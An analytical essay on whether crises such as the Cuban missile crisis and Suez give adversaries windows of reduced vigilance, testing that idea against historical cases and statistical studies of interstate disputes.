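# Crises and emergencies as windows of reduced vigilance for hostile action

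## What a window of reduced vigilance is and how to test for one

A window of reduced vigilance is a period in which a defender is less likely than usual to detect a hostile act or respond to it in time. The defender may be a government, an army, a police force or a company. The suspected cause is usually a crisis, such as a war, pandemic, natural disaster or political upheaval, that pulls people and attention away from ordinary duties. Opportunistic timing occurs when an adversary chooses the moment of a hostile act because the defender is occupied or understaffed. Good evidence of opportunistic timing is much harder to find than examples of it.

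One example is from October 1962. On the morning of 16 October, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, opened a folder containing two urgent items, which former CIA officer Bruce Riedel describes in *JFK's Forgotten Crisis* (Brookings Institution, 2015). The CIA reported Soviet missiles in Cuba. The State Department warned that India and China were close to a full-scale border war, that China would almost certainly win, and that India would then probably ask for American help. Four days later, according to *The 1962 War and Domestic Reactions in China and India* (2024), Chinese troops forded the Namka Chu, a river in the eastern Himalayas, and attacked Indian positions there while other units advanced in the west. The Kennedy administration decided to blockade Cuba that same day, according to the History News Network.

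People who hold that crises distract defenders can cite a diary entry by John Kenneth Galbraith, the American ambassador in New Delhi. The entry, quoted in The Washington Times (2016), records that he had had "a considerable war on my hands" for a week with no guidance from Washington. Hershberg (2012), in *Quietly Encouraging Quasi-Alignment*, also describes Kennedy and the Soviet leader Khrushchev as distracted by Cuba while they responded to the border war.

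The rival claim is that crises put defenders on guard, because senior people are at their desks, forces are on alert and warnings get read. The same weeks offer something for this side too. The State Department had seen the war coming. By the end of October an American and British airlift was under way, with eight Boeing 707s a day each delivering 20 tons of equipment. When Nehru, the Indian prime minister, wrote on 19 November that catastrophe was imminent, Kennedy met his top security officials that night and sent an aircraft carrier group to the Bay of Bengal. (The History News Network adds that Washington was already hurrying transport planes and radios to India a week before the attack. That was before the White House knew about the missiles, so it has no bearing on distraction.)

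### Four conditions

A crisis gives an adversary a usable window only if four things are true:

1. The crisis takes up attention or staff that the defender would otherwise spend on watching for hostile acts or answering them.
2. Detection or response gets worse as a result.
3. The adversary knows it, or believes it firmly enough to act.
4. The adversary can act before the window closes.

People tend not to check whether the first condition, a preoccupied government, led to the second, weaker detection or response. A busy government may have spare capacity or may delegate. The Cuban missile crisis plainly preoccupied Washington in 1962, but detection had not suffered, and it is not obvious that the response to China's attack on India did. On Riedel's account, Galbraith, the US ambassador to India, realized that Washington would send little advice or interference, and he more or less ran American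 policy there alone. Without the Cuban crisis, the airlift might have started sooner, or it might have started on the same day, since Nehru first had to bring himself to ask for help.

Another difficulty with the case is that India, the country under attack, had lowered its guard because its leaders had convinced themselves that China would not fight back on any significant scale, not because of the Cuban missile crisis. If the crisis opened a window at all, it did so by reducing a third party's readiness to help. A test therefore has to specify whose vigilance is in question and for what task.

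The last two conditions concern the adversary, and they rule out many crises. An attacker cannot exploit a crisis that the defender has kept secret from them. Earthquakes come without warning, so an operation that needs three months of preparation can exploit the two weeks of confusion after one only if the preparation is already done.

### Separating attempts from successes

Asking whether the danger is greater during a crisis combines two quantities that can move in opposite directions. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral, Kelly and colleagues at RAND, 2005) defines the risk from a given kind of attack as the product of threat (the probability that the attack occurs), vulnerability (the probability that it does damage if it occurs) and consequence (the expected damage if it does any). The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reviewed more than 60 works and found that the literature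 generally defines terrorism risk by these three components.

For a comparison between crisis and normal times the first two terms do most of the work. Call the number of hostile acts tried in a given time the attempt rate, and the probability that an attempt achieves its aim before someone stops it the success chance. If the average successful attack does the same harm in both periods, then:

risk in the crisis ÷ normal risk = (crisis attempt rate ÷ normal attempt rate) × (crisis success chance ÷ normal success chance)

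Suppose an adversary normally makes ten attempts a year and 30 percent succeed (the numbers are invented). During a crisis, the attempt rate doubles, but the defender's raised alertness cuts the success chance by 40 percent, to 18 percent. Multiplying the two ratios, 2 and 0.6, gives 1.2, so risk rises by 20 percent, from 3 successful attacks a year to 3.6 at the crisis pace. To keep risk at its normal level, alertness would have had to halve the success chance.

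By the definition at the start, the crisis in this example opened no window of reduced vigilance. The defender became more vigilant but was still worse off because more people were trying to get past the defences. A crisis can also reduce vigilance yet leave the defender better off, because it disrupts the attackers even more. Counting successful attacks is not enough to distinguish these situations. A 20 percent rise could result from twice as many attempts against a better defence or the same number against a worse one, and the two cases need different remedies.

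The formula's two ratios are not independent. RAND points out that the threat adapts to whatever affects the likelihood of success, so a visibly weaker guard may bring on more attempts. The assumption of equal harm fails when, for example, hospitals are already full, and the calculation then needs a third ratio for damage. The result is a rate, so its effect also depends on how long it lasts. A 20 percent rise that lasts two weeks adds less than 1 percent to the risk for the year, which may or may not justify cancelling all leave.

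### Three errors in reading cases

Most writers on this subject argue from cases, which mislead in ways that intelligence analysts have studied. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, is a standard treatment of the problem.

One error is to remember only the coincidences. In the chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect*, Heuer describes an experiment in which nurses looked through 100 cards, each standing for a patient, and judged whether a certain symptom went with a certain disease. Both were present on about 25 cards. In one run 18 of 19 subjects saw at least a weak relationship, though the disease was exactly as common among patients without the symptom. More than half had gone by the number of cards showing both. To judge a relationship one needs all four cells of a table, which for crises and attacks might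 look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Crisis weeks | Calm weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 20 | 80 |
| No hostile act | 80 | 320 |

Those twenty coincidences are real, but they don't show that crises attract hostile acts, because a hostile act occurs in one week out of five whether or not there is a crisis. In practice, historians record only the top left cell, where a crisis and a hostile act coincide, and don't compile lists of crises during which nobody attacked. Heuer makes the same point about the idea that states deceive most when the stakes are high. A researcher had collected 68 cases of surprise or deception in strategic operations between 1914 and 1968 and could roughly estimate how often high stakes and deception were both absent, but nobody could say how common deception was when the stakes were low.

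A related mistake is to neglect the base rate, which is how often something would happen with no special cause. In the table, crisis weeks are a fifth of all weeks, so a fifth of hostile acts will fall in them by chance. The base rate also affects how far to trust a judgment about a single case. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another of Heuer's chapters, gives an example from the Vietnam War. A pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80 percent of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85 percent of fighters are Vietnamese and the rest Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes but would also mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 "Cambodian" reports, or 41 percent, would be right. The same reasoning applies to an analyst who can tell timed from untimed attacks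 with 80 percent accuracy. If 15 percent of attacks are deliberately timed to crises, the analyst's verdict of "timed" will be wrong more often than right.

The third error is to infer intent from an event's date. During the Second World War, Londoners inferred German targets from the pattern of bomb hits and chose where to live accordingly, but postwar analysis found the clustering close to random. Heuer connects this error with people's tendency to see central planning where there was accident or local initiative, and to overestimate how far other people's actions are aimed at them.

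Bertil Lintner argues in *China's India War* that Beijing chose to attack India on 20 October 1962 because the date would coincide with the Cuban crisis, which he says the Chinese knew about beforehand from the Soviet leadership. A Hoover Institution essay similarly argues that the missile crisis determined how the war began, proceeded and ended. But Chinese accounts describe the decision as part of a border dispute that had been escalating for almost a year. Mao and his military commission decided in principle on a large attack on 6 October, ten days before Bundy briefed Kennedy on the missiles, and Indian troops began their own push near the disputed Thagla Ridge on the 9th. Kennedy did not announce the discovery of the missiles until the 22nd. Chinese leaders had certainly considered what Washington might do, but they were reassured by a conversation in Warsaw in June, when an American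 diplomat told their ambassador that the United States would not, under the existing circumstances, back a Nationalist invasion from Taiwan.

Lintner could still be right. Moscow may have told Beijing about the missiles, and someone in Beijing may have reasoned that a confrontation was coming. But the match between the two dates is not enough to show this. We would need a record of Chinese planners moving or keeping the date because they expected a confrontation.

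### Using a crisis, waiting for one, causing one

Intent is easier to establish when someone writes it down. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, an adviser in the British Labour government, told superiors in a memo that it was "a very good day" to release anything they wanted to bury. Zhuravskaya (2017), in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*, cites the memo alongside Russia's move into Georgia on 8 August 2008, the opening day of the Beijing Olympics. The memo is better evidence of intent because Moore stated the reason for the timing, whereas Zhuravskaya gives only the date for the Georgian case.

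Moore used a crisis that happened to be there. Waiting for one is harder, because the actor must have an operation ready and be willing to hold it back. Durante and Zhuravskaya, in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, tested for this kind of timing in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They selected scheduled events from political and sports calendars for 2001 to 2011 that actually dominated American television news, and compared their dates with those of Israeli attacks. Israel attacked on 53.2 percent of the days just before such events and on 38.7 percent of other days, a ratio of about 1.4.

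The result is persuasive because the pattern is absent for targeted killings, which the Israeli military treats as too urgent to postpone, and for operations without heavy weapons, which are less likely to kill civilians and so to bring bad publicity. The attacks correlate only with predictable events. One explanation for the one-day lag is that coverage on the day after an attack includes more funerals and interviews with relatives. Palestinian attacks show no such timing, so a finding about one party to a conflict may not hold even for the other.

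The distracted party in this study was a television audience, so the study is evidence that a military can time its operations to other people's inattention, but it does not show that defenders became less vigilant. Also, if the other days are a fair comparison, roughly three-quarters of the attacks on the eve of big events would have happened anyway, so even with the pattern established, nobody could say that a particular attack was timed.

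An attacker who postpones an operation until a crisis lowers the attempt rate in the calm before it and raises the rate during it. This increases the ratio of the crisis rate to the calm rate, though the yearly total may not change. Attackers who exploit a crisis on impulse are more likely to add attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

An attacker who causes a crisis in order to exploit it, for instance by setting a fire to draw the guards away, controls the timing of both the crisis and the attack. Such cases belong to the study of deception and sabotage, and the evidence about attackers who use or wait for crises does not apply to them.

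### The order of work

An assessor facing a possible case can take the questions in this order:

1. Was the act timed to the crisis? The evidence to look for is when the adversary was ready, what else was pressing, and whether anyone recorded a reason. The Soviet intervention in Hungary during the Suez crisis of 1956 is the classic case to practise on.
2. How common is such timing? This takes counts of attacks in crisis and in calm, with all four cells filled.
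3. Has the guard dropped? Staffing is a clue, but detection rates and response times are the real measure, including whether people can still pick out signals of an attack from the noise around them.
4. What has strengthened the guard? Alerts, extra patrols and a wary public count on this side.
5. What is the net effect? Only now do the two ratios get multiplied.

The first two questions concern the number of attempts, and the next two concern the chance that an attempt succeeds. A forecaster has no act to explain yet and can start at the second question. If a ratio is unknown, the assessor can use a range. For example, if attempts might rise by 0 to 100 percent and the chance of success might fall by 0 to 40 percent, risk during the crisis is between 0.6 and 2 times normal. The assessor does not yet know whether the crisis has raised the risk.

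## Deciding whether an attack was timed to a crisis: Hungary and Suez, 1956

In late October 1956 Soviet leaders were deciding what to do about a revolution in Hungary when Israel, and then Britain and France, attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal. On 4 November Soviet forces crushed the revolution. Many people have since suspected that Moscow struck then because the Western powers were busy and divided. *The 1956 Hungarian Revolution*, a declassified history from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, opens with a version of this view, that the attack on Egypt diverted the world's attention and gave the Soviet Union cover.

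The Soviet Union could have benefited from the cover of the Suez crisis without having planned to. To show that Soviet leaders timed their attack on Hungary to the crisis, we need to know why they chose the date, and for 1956 the evidence is unusually good. Vladimir Malin, a senior party official, took handwritten notes at meetings of the Presidium, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. The Russian archives released Malin's *Working Notes from the Session of the CPSU CC Presidium* (1956) in the 1990s, and the historian Mark Kramer translated and interpreted them for the Cold War International History Project's *New Evidence on 1953, 1956 Crises*. Nobody kept a verbatim transcript, so the notes may leave out some of what was said.

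### The two crises day by day

On 26 July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and three months of British, French and American diplomacy had failed to change his mind. In Hungary the trouble began on 23 October with a student march in sympathy with Poland, where Khrushchev had just called off a military threat against a new, more independent leadership. Hungarian state security troops fired on a crowd outside Budapest's main radio station, and people across the city revolted. Imre Nagy, a reform-minded communist, became prime minister.

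| Date | Hungary and Moscow | Egypt and the West |
|---|---|---|
| 23 Oct | Rising in Budapest; the Presidium sends in troops over one member's objection | British, French and Israeli envoys are meeting at Sèvres, near Paris, to plan the attack on Egypt (22–24 Oct) |
| 24 Oct | Soviet units enter Budapest and the fighting spreads | The Sèvres talks end |
| 28 Oct | The Presidium backs Nagy's government and a ceasefire | The UN Security Council takes up Hungary; Israel is mobilising |
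| 29 Oct | The ceasefire largely holds | Israel invades Sinai |
| 30 Oct | The Presidium unanimously prefers negotiation and is ready to withdraw its troops | Britain and France send Egypt an ultimatum |
| 31 Oct | The Presidium reverses itself and chooses invasion | Britain and France begin bombing Egypt |
| 1 Nov | Nagy declares neutrality and leaves the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance | The UN General Assembly opens an emergency session on Suez |
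| 2–3 Nov | Khrushchev wins the support of Tito, the Yugoslav leader | The Assembly calls for a ceasefire in Egypt |
| 4 Nov | Soviet forces attack across Hungary | The Assembly calls on Moscow to stop |
| 5 Nov | Heavy fighting in Budapest | British and French paratroops land at Port Said |
| 6 Nov | Soviet leaders quarrel over the new Hungarian regime | Britain and France accept a ceasefire; Eisenhower wins re-election |

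The order of events counts against the suspicion that the Soviet Union timed its intervention in Hungary to the Suez crisis. Soviet troops first entered Budapest five days before Israel attacked Egypt, when there was no war there to distract the West. The day after the Israeli attack, when the West had a second emergency to deal with, the Soviet Presidium decided to hold back.

### What Soviet leaders told each other

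Suez first comes up on 28 October, when Khrushchev says, in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's translation of that day's notes, that the English and French are in a real mess in Egypt and that "we shouldn't get caught in the same company." The fighting in Egypt had not started, so he meant a political mess. Kramer reads this as a warning that letting the crisis drag on would trap the Soviet Union as the canal dispute had trapped Britain and France. But Khrushchev was speaking in favour of a Hungarian government declaration that called for Soviet troops to leave Budapest, so he may equally have meant that the Soviet Union should not join two colonial powers in bullying a small country. In that case, Suez was at that point a reason for restraint.

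On 30 October Marshal Zhukov, the defence minister, was ready to withdraw Soviet troops from Budapest and, if necessary, from all of Hungary. Khrushchev described two options, either military occupation or withdrawal and negotiation, and even the hardliners accepted the peaceful one. Israel had invaded Egypt the day before, but nobody mentions Egypt in Malin's notes of the discussion.

The next day Khrushchev argued for the opposite course. He said that leaving Hungary would give the Americans, English and French a great boost, that they would take it for weakness and go on the offensive, and that his own party would not accept it. "To Egypt they will then add Hungary," Malin recorded him saying. Khrushchev thought his rivals were winning in Egypt and would turn to Hungary next, whereas someone who wanted to exploit a distraction would have argued that the West was occupied elsewhere and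 that the chance might not last. He did predict that there would be no large-scale war, so he had considered how the West might respond, but Malin recorded no link between that forecast and the fighting in Egypt.

Anastas Mikoyan, the Presidium member who had opposed sending troops on 23 October, returned from Budapest too late for the vote. On 1 November he asked his colleagues to wait another 10 to 15 days. A delay that long would have outlasted the war in Egypt, so anyone hoping to exploit the war had reason to object, but the objections in Malin's record are about Hungary and its neighbours. Mikhail Suslov, who had been in Budapest with Mikoyan, replied that only an occupation could produce a government that supported Moscow. Dmitrii Shepilov, the foreign minister, feared that "things in Czechoslovakia will collapse."

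One remark at that meeting is harder to place. Nikolai Bulganin, the prime minister, said that the international situation had changed and that without action "we will lose Hungary." The translator's note to the passage lists what he might have had in mind:

- Hungary's break with the Warsaw Pact
- the start of British and French operations against Egypt
- China's decision to support an invasion
- new intelligence about the West's position on Hungary
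- warnings from neighbouring communist governments

The operations in Egypt and the intelligence about the West would fit both a theory of opportunism and the fear that Khrushchev had expressed the day before.

The quotation that best supports the opportunist reading comes from outside the Presidium. On the night of 2 November, Khrushchev met Tito on the island of Brioni to win his support for the invasion. Veljko Mićunović, the Yugoslav ambassador in Moscow, wrote up the conversation straight afterwards. Kramer cites Mićunović's published diary for Khrushchev's comment that Suez provided a "favorable moment" for a large military operation. According to the same diary, Khrushchev said the British and French were bogged down in Suez and "we are stuck in Hungary."

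Khrushchev made the remark two days after he adopted the plan on 31 October. The day before the remark, he had failed to persuade the Polish leader, and he was now trying to persuade a hesitant ally, so he had a reason to mention that the moment was favourable. The remark shows that he had noticed the West's difficulty before the troops attacked on 4 November, and noticing it may have helped him to go through with the plan. But the remark is weak evidence about why he adopted the plan.

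Soviet leaders also had to divide their attention between Suez and Hungary. On 4 November, with the invasion under way, the Presidium discussed taking a more active part in helping Egypt, including by staging a demonstration at the English embassy. Kramer infers that Hungary had until then kept Soviet leaders from responding properly to Suez. He also cites Sándor Kopácsi, the Budapest police chief who joined the rebels. Kopácsi recalled that the head of the KGB, while arresting him, said Suez had caught Moscow by surprise and forced it to act in Hungary because the region was important for any operations in the Near East. This account depends on Kopácsi's memory of what the KGB chief told him, but if it is true, Suez helped cause the invasion because Moscow saw it as a danger, not because it was a distraction.

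### Why 31 October

A claim that an attack was timed to a crisis has to be weighed against other events around the same date. On 30 October a mob stormed the Budapest party headquarters and took bloody revenge on disarmed security troops, and three Hungarian tanks sent to help the defenders changed sides. Newsreels of the violence were showing in Moscow when the Presidium met the next day. Mikoyan and Suslov had reported by telephone that the remaining rebels would not give up peacefully, and Nagy had told them that he wanted to leave the Warsaw Pact. Students were demonstrating in Romania and, according to reports reaching Moscow, in Slovakia. Any of these could explain the Presidium's change of mind within 24 hours, regardless of events in Egypt.

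Soviet policy may also have changed less than it seems. Kramer thinks that on 30 October the Presidium may briefly have been willing to accept the end of communism in Hungary. If so, something drastic must have happened overnight, and Suez is a candidate. The Hungarian historian Csaba Békés disagrees in *Sixty Years On* (2016). He argues that the offer to withdraw always required Nagy to keep the communist system and stay in the Soviet bloc. Even Mikoyan, the most liberal voice on Hungary, said on 1 November that Moscow could not let the country leave its camp. If Békés is right, Soviet leaders had the same aim on both days, and on 31 October they gave up hope of achieving it without an invasion.

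The hour of the first British and French air raids also affects whether Khrushchev could have been reacting to them. Kramer puts them early in the morning of 31 October and writes that reports of success were already flooding into Moscow when the Presidium met. Histories of the Suez campaign generally put the first bombs at nightfall, about half a day after the ultimatum ran out. Malin's notes give no starting time for the meeting. If the Presidium met by day and the bombing began at nightfall, Khrushchev was reacting to the Israeli advance, the ultimatum and his own forecast of an allied victory. These could have made him fear looking weak just as much. But it would be wrong to say that Moscow took advantage of British and French forces being tied down in Egypt, because their operations had hardly begun.

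Kramer is also hard to follow on the quarrel inside NATO. He concludes that it clearly hastened the Soviet decision, yet he also writes that it was not fully evident on 31 October and that Soviet leaders assumed the United States would back its allies. One sign to the contrary had come on the evening of 30 October in New York, when Britain and France vetoed an American resolution on the fighting in Egypt. Perhaps nobody in Moscow had taken in the veto, in which case Soviet leaders did not know about the split they were supposedly exploiting.

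The military preparations are also evidence against a link to Suez. In July, visiting Soviet generals found that the garrison in Hungary had no plan for large-scale unrest, although Moscow had required all its commanders in Eastern Europe to prepare one after the 1953 rising in East Germany. They had a plan ready on 20 July, six days before Nasser nationalised the canal. It provided for tens of thousands of troops at three to six hours' notice. The garrison was on full combat alert by 21 October, the day before the Sèvres talks opened.

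That plan served for the first intervention. The November invasion needed a new one, which Zhukov was ordered to draw up on 31 October. Marshal Konev took command on 1 November and attacked on the 4th. Moscow cannot have had an operation ready and been waiting for the West to be distracted, because only four days passed between the decision and the attack, and Khrushchev spent part of that time flying around Eastern Europe to consult his allies. It could still have exploited a crisis that happened to coincide, but its commanders did not act as if the West were too busy to respond. One of their first tasks was to put enough troops on the Austrian border to forestall a Western intervention.

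### What would have happened without Suez

Kramer has no doubt that the Presidium would have approved the invasion even without the Suez crisis, but thinks the crisis made it come sooner. Gusztáv Kecskés, in *Az „ikerválság”* (2016), also allows Suez no more than a secondary effect, because the Kremlin had been debating Hungary's fate for days before the attack on Egypt. The earlier debate is not enough to show this, since it had led the Presidium to settle on withdrawal.

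Békés makes a better argument by comparing Hungary with a similar invasion that didn't coincide with a crisis like Suez. When Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 to rescue communist rule, the Western alliance was not divided as it had been over Suez, yet it was just as passive. President Johnson condemned the invasion in public and within weeks was privately proposing a summit with the Soviet leader, Brezhnev. Békés concludes that Western governments did nothing for Hungary in 1956 because they accepted that Eastern Europe lay in the Soviet sphere, and that Suez gave Washington a handy excuse.

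The comparison is useful but imperfect. Washington had distractions in 1968 too, with half a million American troops in Vietnam. The war was one of the subjects Johnson wanted to discuss with Brezhnev. The Soviet nuclear arsenal was also far larger than in 1956, which gave the West more reason for caution. The Czechoslovak army did not fight, so there was no armed resistance to support.

Poland offers a closer comparison, because John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, had already ruled out the kind of military response there that Suez is supposed to have prevented in Hungary. On 21 October 1956, before the Hungarian rising and eight days before Israel attacked Egypt, a television interviewer asked him what the United States would do if Soviet troops put down the unrest in Poland. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Dulles replied that he did not think it would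 send troops into Poland or East Germany, since that would set off a world war.

The relevant comparisons for Soviet behaviour are the occasions when Moscow used force inside its bloc with no Suez war going on: East Germany in 1953, Budapest on 24 October 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. They make it likely that the Soviet Union would have invaded Hungary anyway, but they don't show when. Mikoyan's proposal gives a rough limit on how far Suez could have changed the date. He asked for 15 days, the longest delay anyone is known to have requested after the reversal. If Suez was the deciding factor against him, and if his negotiations would have failed, it brought the invasion forward by about two weeks.

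### What Washington was attending to

Because the crisis in Egypt did not distract Hungary's own fighters, any window for the Soviet attack depended on a third party being less ready to help, as with India in 1962. For Hungary, the third party that mattered was the United States.

Washington's leaders were busy with Suez and the election, but much of what they missed in Hungary had nothing to do with either. The Office of the Secretary of Defense describes Dulles as focused on the canal dispute since the summer. Eisenhower was campaigning for re-election, with the vote due on 6 November, and learned of the Polish crisis on a flight to Denver, from a message drawn mostly from press reports. The American legation in Budapest, however, had no radio transmitter, because the FBI had refused to let the Hungarians operate one in Washington and Hungary had retaliated. The legation lost contact when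 the telegraph and telephone lines went dead within hours of the rising, and on 29 October two of its staff had to carry copies of its cables to Vienna. It also had no minister until 2 November, because the new one had bargained for a sea voyage and a long leave before taking up the post.

The election affected American action at the UN, though not by much. On 25 October Dulles was already worried that people would say the government had been "caught napping." Eisenhower was willing to wait until the following Monday for allied support, so that nobody could accuse him of chasing the votes of Americans with roots in Eastern Europe, but the Security Council met on Sunday 28 October. Britain had wanted to leave the matter for the General Assembly's session on 12 November, pointing out that Moscow could veto any resolution and could claim that Hungary's government had asked for its help. France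 objected to a committee of inquiry because of its own position in Algeria. These reasons seem enough to explain both governments' reluctance, even if they did not have their plans for Egypt in mind.

After Israel attacked, Washington had to oppose its own allies. The State Department's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30* records a telephone call on the afternoon of 30 October in which Dulles told Eisenhower it was a "great tragedy" that Britain and France were doing this just when the whole Soviet fabric was collapsing. The Hungarian question then remained unresolved in the Security Council until the Soviet attack on 4 November. American attention to military danger did not lapse in the same way, and in early November the air defences even reacted to false alarms.

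If Suez had not distracted it, Washington could have pushed harder and sooner for a UN resolution, but this probably would not have stopped the invasion. The American mission in New York had concluded that UN involvement was unlikely to change the immediate course of events. American policy adopted in July favoured gradual change in Eastern Europe over revolution, and officials had no plan for a long uprising because they did not think one possible. Békés considers whether the United States could have traded a withdrawal of its troops from a Western European country for a Soviet withdrawal from Hungary, but doubts that this would have freed Hungary. Bulgaria, for example, stayed communist without a Soviet garrison.

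Suez may have helped Moscow by limiting the diplomatic damage from Hungary. Kramer cites a Soviet foreign ministry report from December 1956 on the anger in India, Pakistan, Indonesia and other Asian countries, where governments were comparing Hungary with the attack on Egypt. Without that attack, all of the anger would have been directed at the Soviet Union.

### Whether the Suez allies used Hungary

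Britain, France and Israel could also be suspected of timing their attack to the Soviet Union's trouble in Poland and then Hungary, since they were making their plans at Sèvres during it. Kecskés thinks that the turmoil must have come up in the talks, but finds that it did not affect the choice of date. The British and French used it to reassure the Israelis, who were afraid of a Soviet counter-attack. A distraction can therefore matter to an attack without setting its date, by making a nervous partner more willing to take part, and an investigator who looked only for a change in the timetable would miss this.

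### Tests for other cases

**Decision records.** The most useful records show what the people who chose the date told each other before they chose it. Remarks made afterwards, or to an ally who needs persuading, count for less. A remark's weight also depends on how likely it would be if the timing were a coincidence. Almost any leader who attacks during a rival's crisis will notice the crisis and mention it to someone, so "favorable moment" on 2 November does little to show whether the timing was deliberate. The same words on 30 October, from someone arguing for invasion, would have been strong evidence that it was.

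An analyst can compare the date the attacker was first able to act with the date of the attack. A force that was ready for weeks and moved only when the crisis broke may have been waiting for it. If the attacker moved as soon as it could after a separate provocation, it probably wasn't waiting for the crisis. Times matter as well as dates, because a difference of twelve hours can mean that the supposed cause came after the decision to attack.

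An analyst choosing a comparison case without the distraction first needs to decide whether it is meant to explain the attacker's choice or the defender's response, because a single case may suit only one of them. The 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia is better evidence of Western passivity than of why Soviet leaders invaded Hungary when they did. The next step is to list the other differences between the cases and consider how each would bias the result. An earlier decision by the same people is often a better match than a famous crisis twelve years later.

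Measuring how often states attack while a rival is busy requires counting cases over many years and many pairs of states, so a single case could not show this even if it passed all three tests.

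## Estimating how often states strike while a rival is busy

If crises tempt adversaries, states should start more disputes in years when a powerful opponent is at war elsewhere than in years when it is at peace. Kim and James (2016), in *The Paradox of Power Asymmetry*, looked for that pattern around the United States, the dominant power during their study period of 1946 to 2000. Their preoccupation hypothesis is that weaker states that dislike the international order challenge it more often while the dominant power is fighting a significant war. The war uses up American forces, so a challenger may doubt that the United States would be able or willing to punish anyone else.

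### Disputes while the United States is at war

Kim and James used the standard catalogue of militarized interstate disputes, which are episodes where one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Each observation pairs one country with the United States for one year, and the outcome is the number of disputes that country started that year against any state. They included disputes with states other than the United States because they reasoned that a country can also challenge the American order by attacking a neighbour the United States would normally protect.

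Kim and James count a year as busy if the United States was in a war, meaning a conflict with more than 1,000 casualties. Dissatisfaction is harder to observe, so they infer it from a state's alliance treaties. Their main score, tau-b, compares the state's alliances with America's and runs from −1 for opposite alliances to +1 for identical ones. They fit count regression models, most of which also account for the state's disputes in the previous year. The controls include the state's distance from Washington, American unemployment, whether it was the first year of a presidential term, and whether the Vietnam War was over. Some versions add the state's economic growth or its territorial claims.

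An American war on its own made no consistent difference. What mattered was the combination of a war and a state's alliances. In one of the main models the estimates work out as:

disputes in war years ÷ disputes in other years = e^(−0.044 − 0.477 × tau-b)

The ratio is 0.91 for a state with the average tau-b of about 0.11, meaning 9 percent fewer disputes while the United States is at war. It rises to 1.10 at a tau-b of −0.3 and 1.21 at −0.5. Kim and James find a statistically reliable increase only below −0.3, a range that contains just 87 of their 7,333 observations. If the hypothesis holds at all, it holds for a very small group of strongly opposed states.

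Their raw counts look similar. The table shows the country-years in which a state started at least one dispute, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| | United States not at war | United States at war |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied states (tau-b of 0 or less) | 580 of 3,559 (16.3%) | 208 of 1,207 (17.2%) |
| Satisfied states (tau-b above 0) | 309 of 1,819 (17.0%) | 96 of 756 (12.7%) |

Dissatisfied states were barely more aggressive in American war years than in other years, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Kim and James compare dissatisfied with satisfied states within the war years and count the significant gap between them as support for their hypothesis. But most of that gap comes from satisfied states starting fewer disputes, which may have nothing to do with opportunity, since some of them may have been fighting alongside the Americans. For all states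 together, the share starting a dispute in American war years was 0.94 times the share in other years.

Direct challenges to the United States were not unusually common in American war years either. Those years make up 27 percent of the observations and account for 33 of the 139 disputes, or 24 percent. Kim and James stress that four of the five disputes that reached the level of war fell in American war years, but a war against the United States makes the year an American war year almost by definition.

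The measure of "busy" is crude. It treats Vietnam at its height the same as the few weeks of the 1991 Gulf War, and it counts a dispute in January as wartime if the war broke out that August. Kim and James also tried subtracting the power of America's wartime opponents and the potential challenger from American power. The combined effect of this measure and alliances was significant in five of six models. But the measure captures strength rather than attention, and Kim and James report that a large American lead in power restrained only the friendly states.

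Years when the United States was busy may also differ from other years in ways unrelated to distraction. The study has thousands of observations but only a handful of American wars, so its estimate of the wars' effect also includes the effects of other events during Korea and Vietnam, such as decolonisation or Soviet arms deliveries. The margins of error account for similarities within a country from year to year, but not for events that affected many countries in the same year.

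Kim and James illustrate the hypothesis with the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the fighting between Pakistan and India at Kargil in 1999. They offer no evidence of what the planners were thinking in either case, and American combat troops had already been out of Vietnam for six months by October 1973.

### Rivals with troubles of their own

For most quarrelling neighbours, a civil war in one of the two countries is a more immediate distraction than an American war, because it occupies the potential victim's own army. In *Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad*, Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz studied pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting each other. New disputes began in 4.3 percent of the years when one of the pair had a civil war, compared with 2.1 percent of other years.

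Disputes about the civil wars themselves account for this whole doubling, which could be mistaken for opportunism. The study sorted 431 cases in which a dispute coincided with a civil war by what the dispute was about. There were about 150 more disputes than the normal rate would produce, and in 156 cases the use of force concerned the civil war itself, for example because a neighbour was helping the rebels or a government was chasing them across the border. Without these cases, the rate in civil-war years was just over 2 percent, practically the same as in other years. An opportunist would start disputes over unrelated matters, such as an old border claim, and these were no more common than usual.

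Gleditsch and colleagues point out that an average can stay unchanged because two opposite effects offset each other. Some states may attack because a neighbour is weak, while others may put off quarrels they would otherwise have had. A government fighting rebels, for instance, has good reason to avoid a second front. A real change of 10 percent would also be hard to detect with only about 150 unrelated disputes to count. Gleditsch and colleagues consider Iraq's attack on revolutionary Iran a plausible case of opportunism, and a few such cases are compatible with an average effect near zero.

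Better evidence for opportunism comes from states with many enemies. In *Rivalry, Uncertainty, and Militarized Compellent Threats*, Atkinson, Jackson and Williford (2021) studied threats of force meant to make an established rival give something up. Such threats were rare between 1918 and 2001, with 134 in 9,290 observations. A state's yearly chance of receiving one from a given rival was 1.18 percent if it had no other rivals and 2.14 percent if it had eleven. States with many other rivals also made fewer threats, as one would expect if leaders consider what each side can spare.

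Eleven rivals is an extreme number, and each additional one raises the odds of a threat by only about 6 percent. A state can also be at peace with all eleven, so counting its rivals does not show whether it is busy with them. States with that many rivals tend to be great powers with quarrels in several regions, and the model controls for whether the threatening state is a major power but not for whether its target is.

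Atkinson and colleagues cite Pakistan, which went to war with India in 1965 partly because it believed India could not or would not defend Kashmir after its defeat by China in 1962. This was a judgement about India's lasting weakness. Pakistan did not attack in the autumn of 1962, when the Indian army was busy in the Himalayas.

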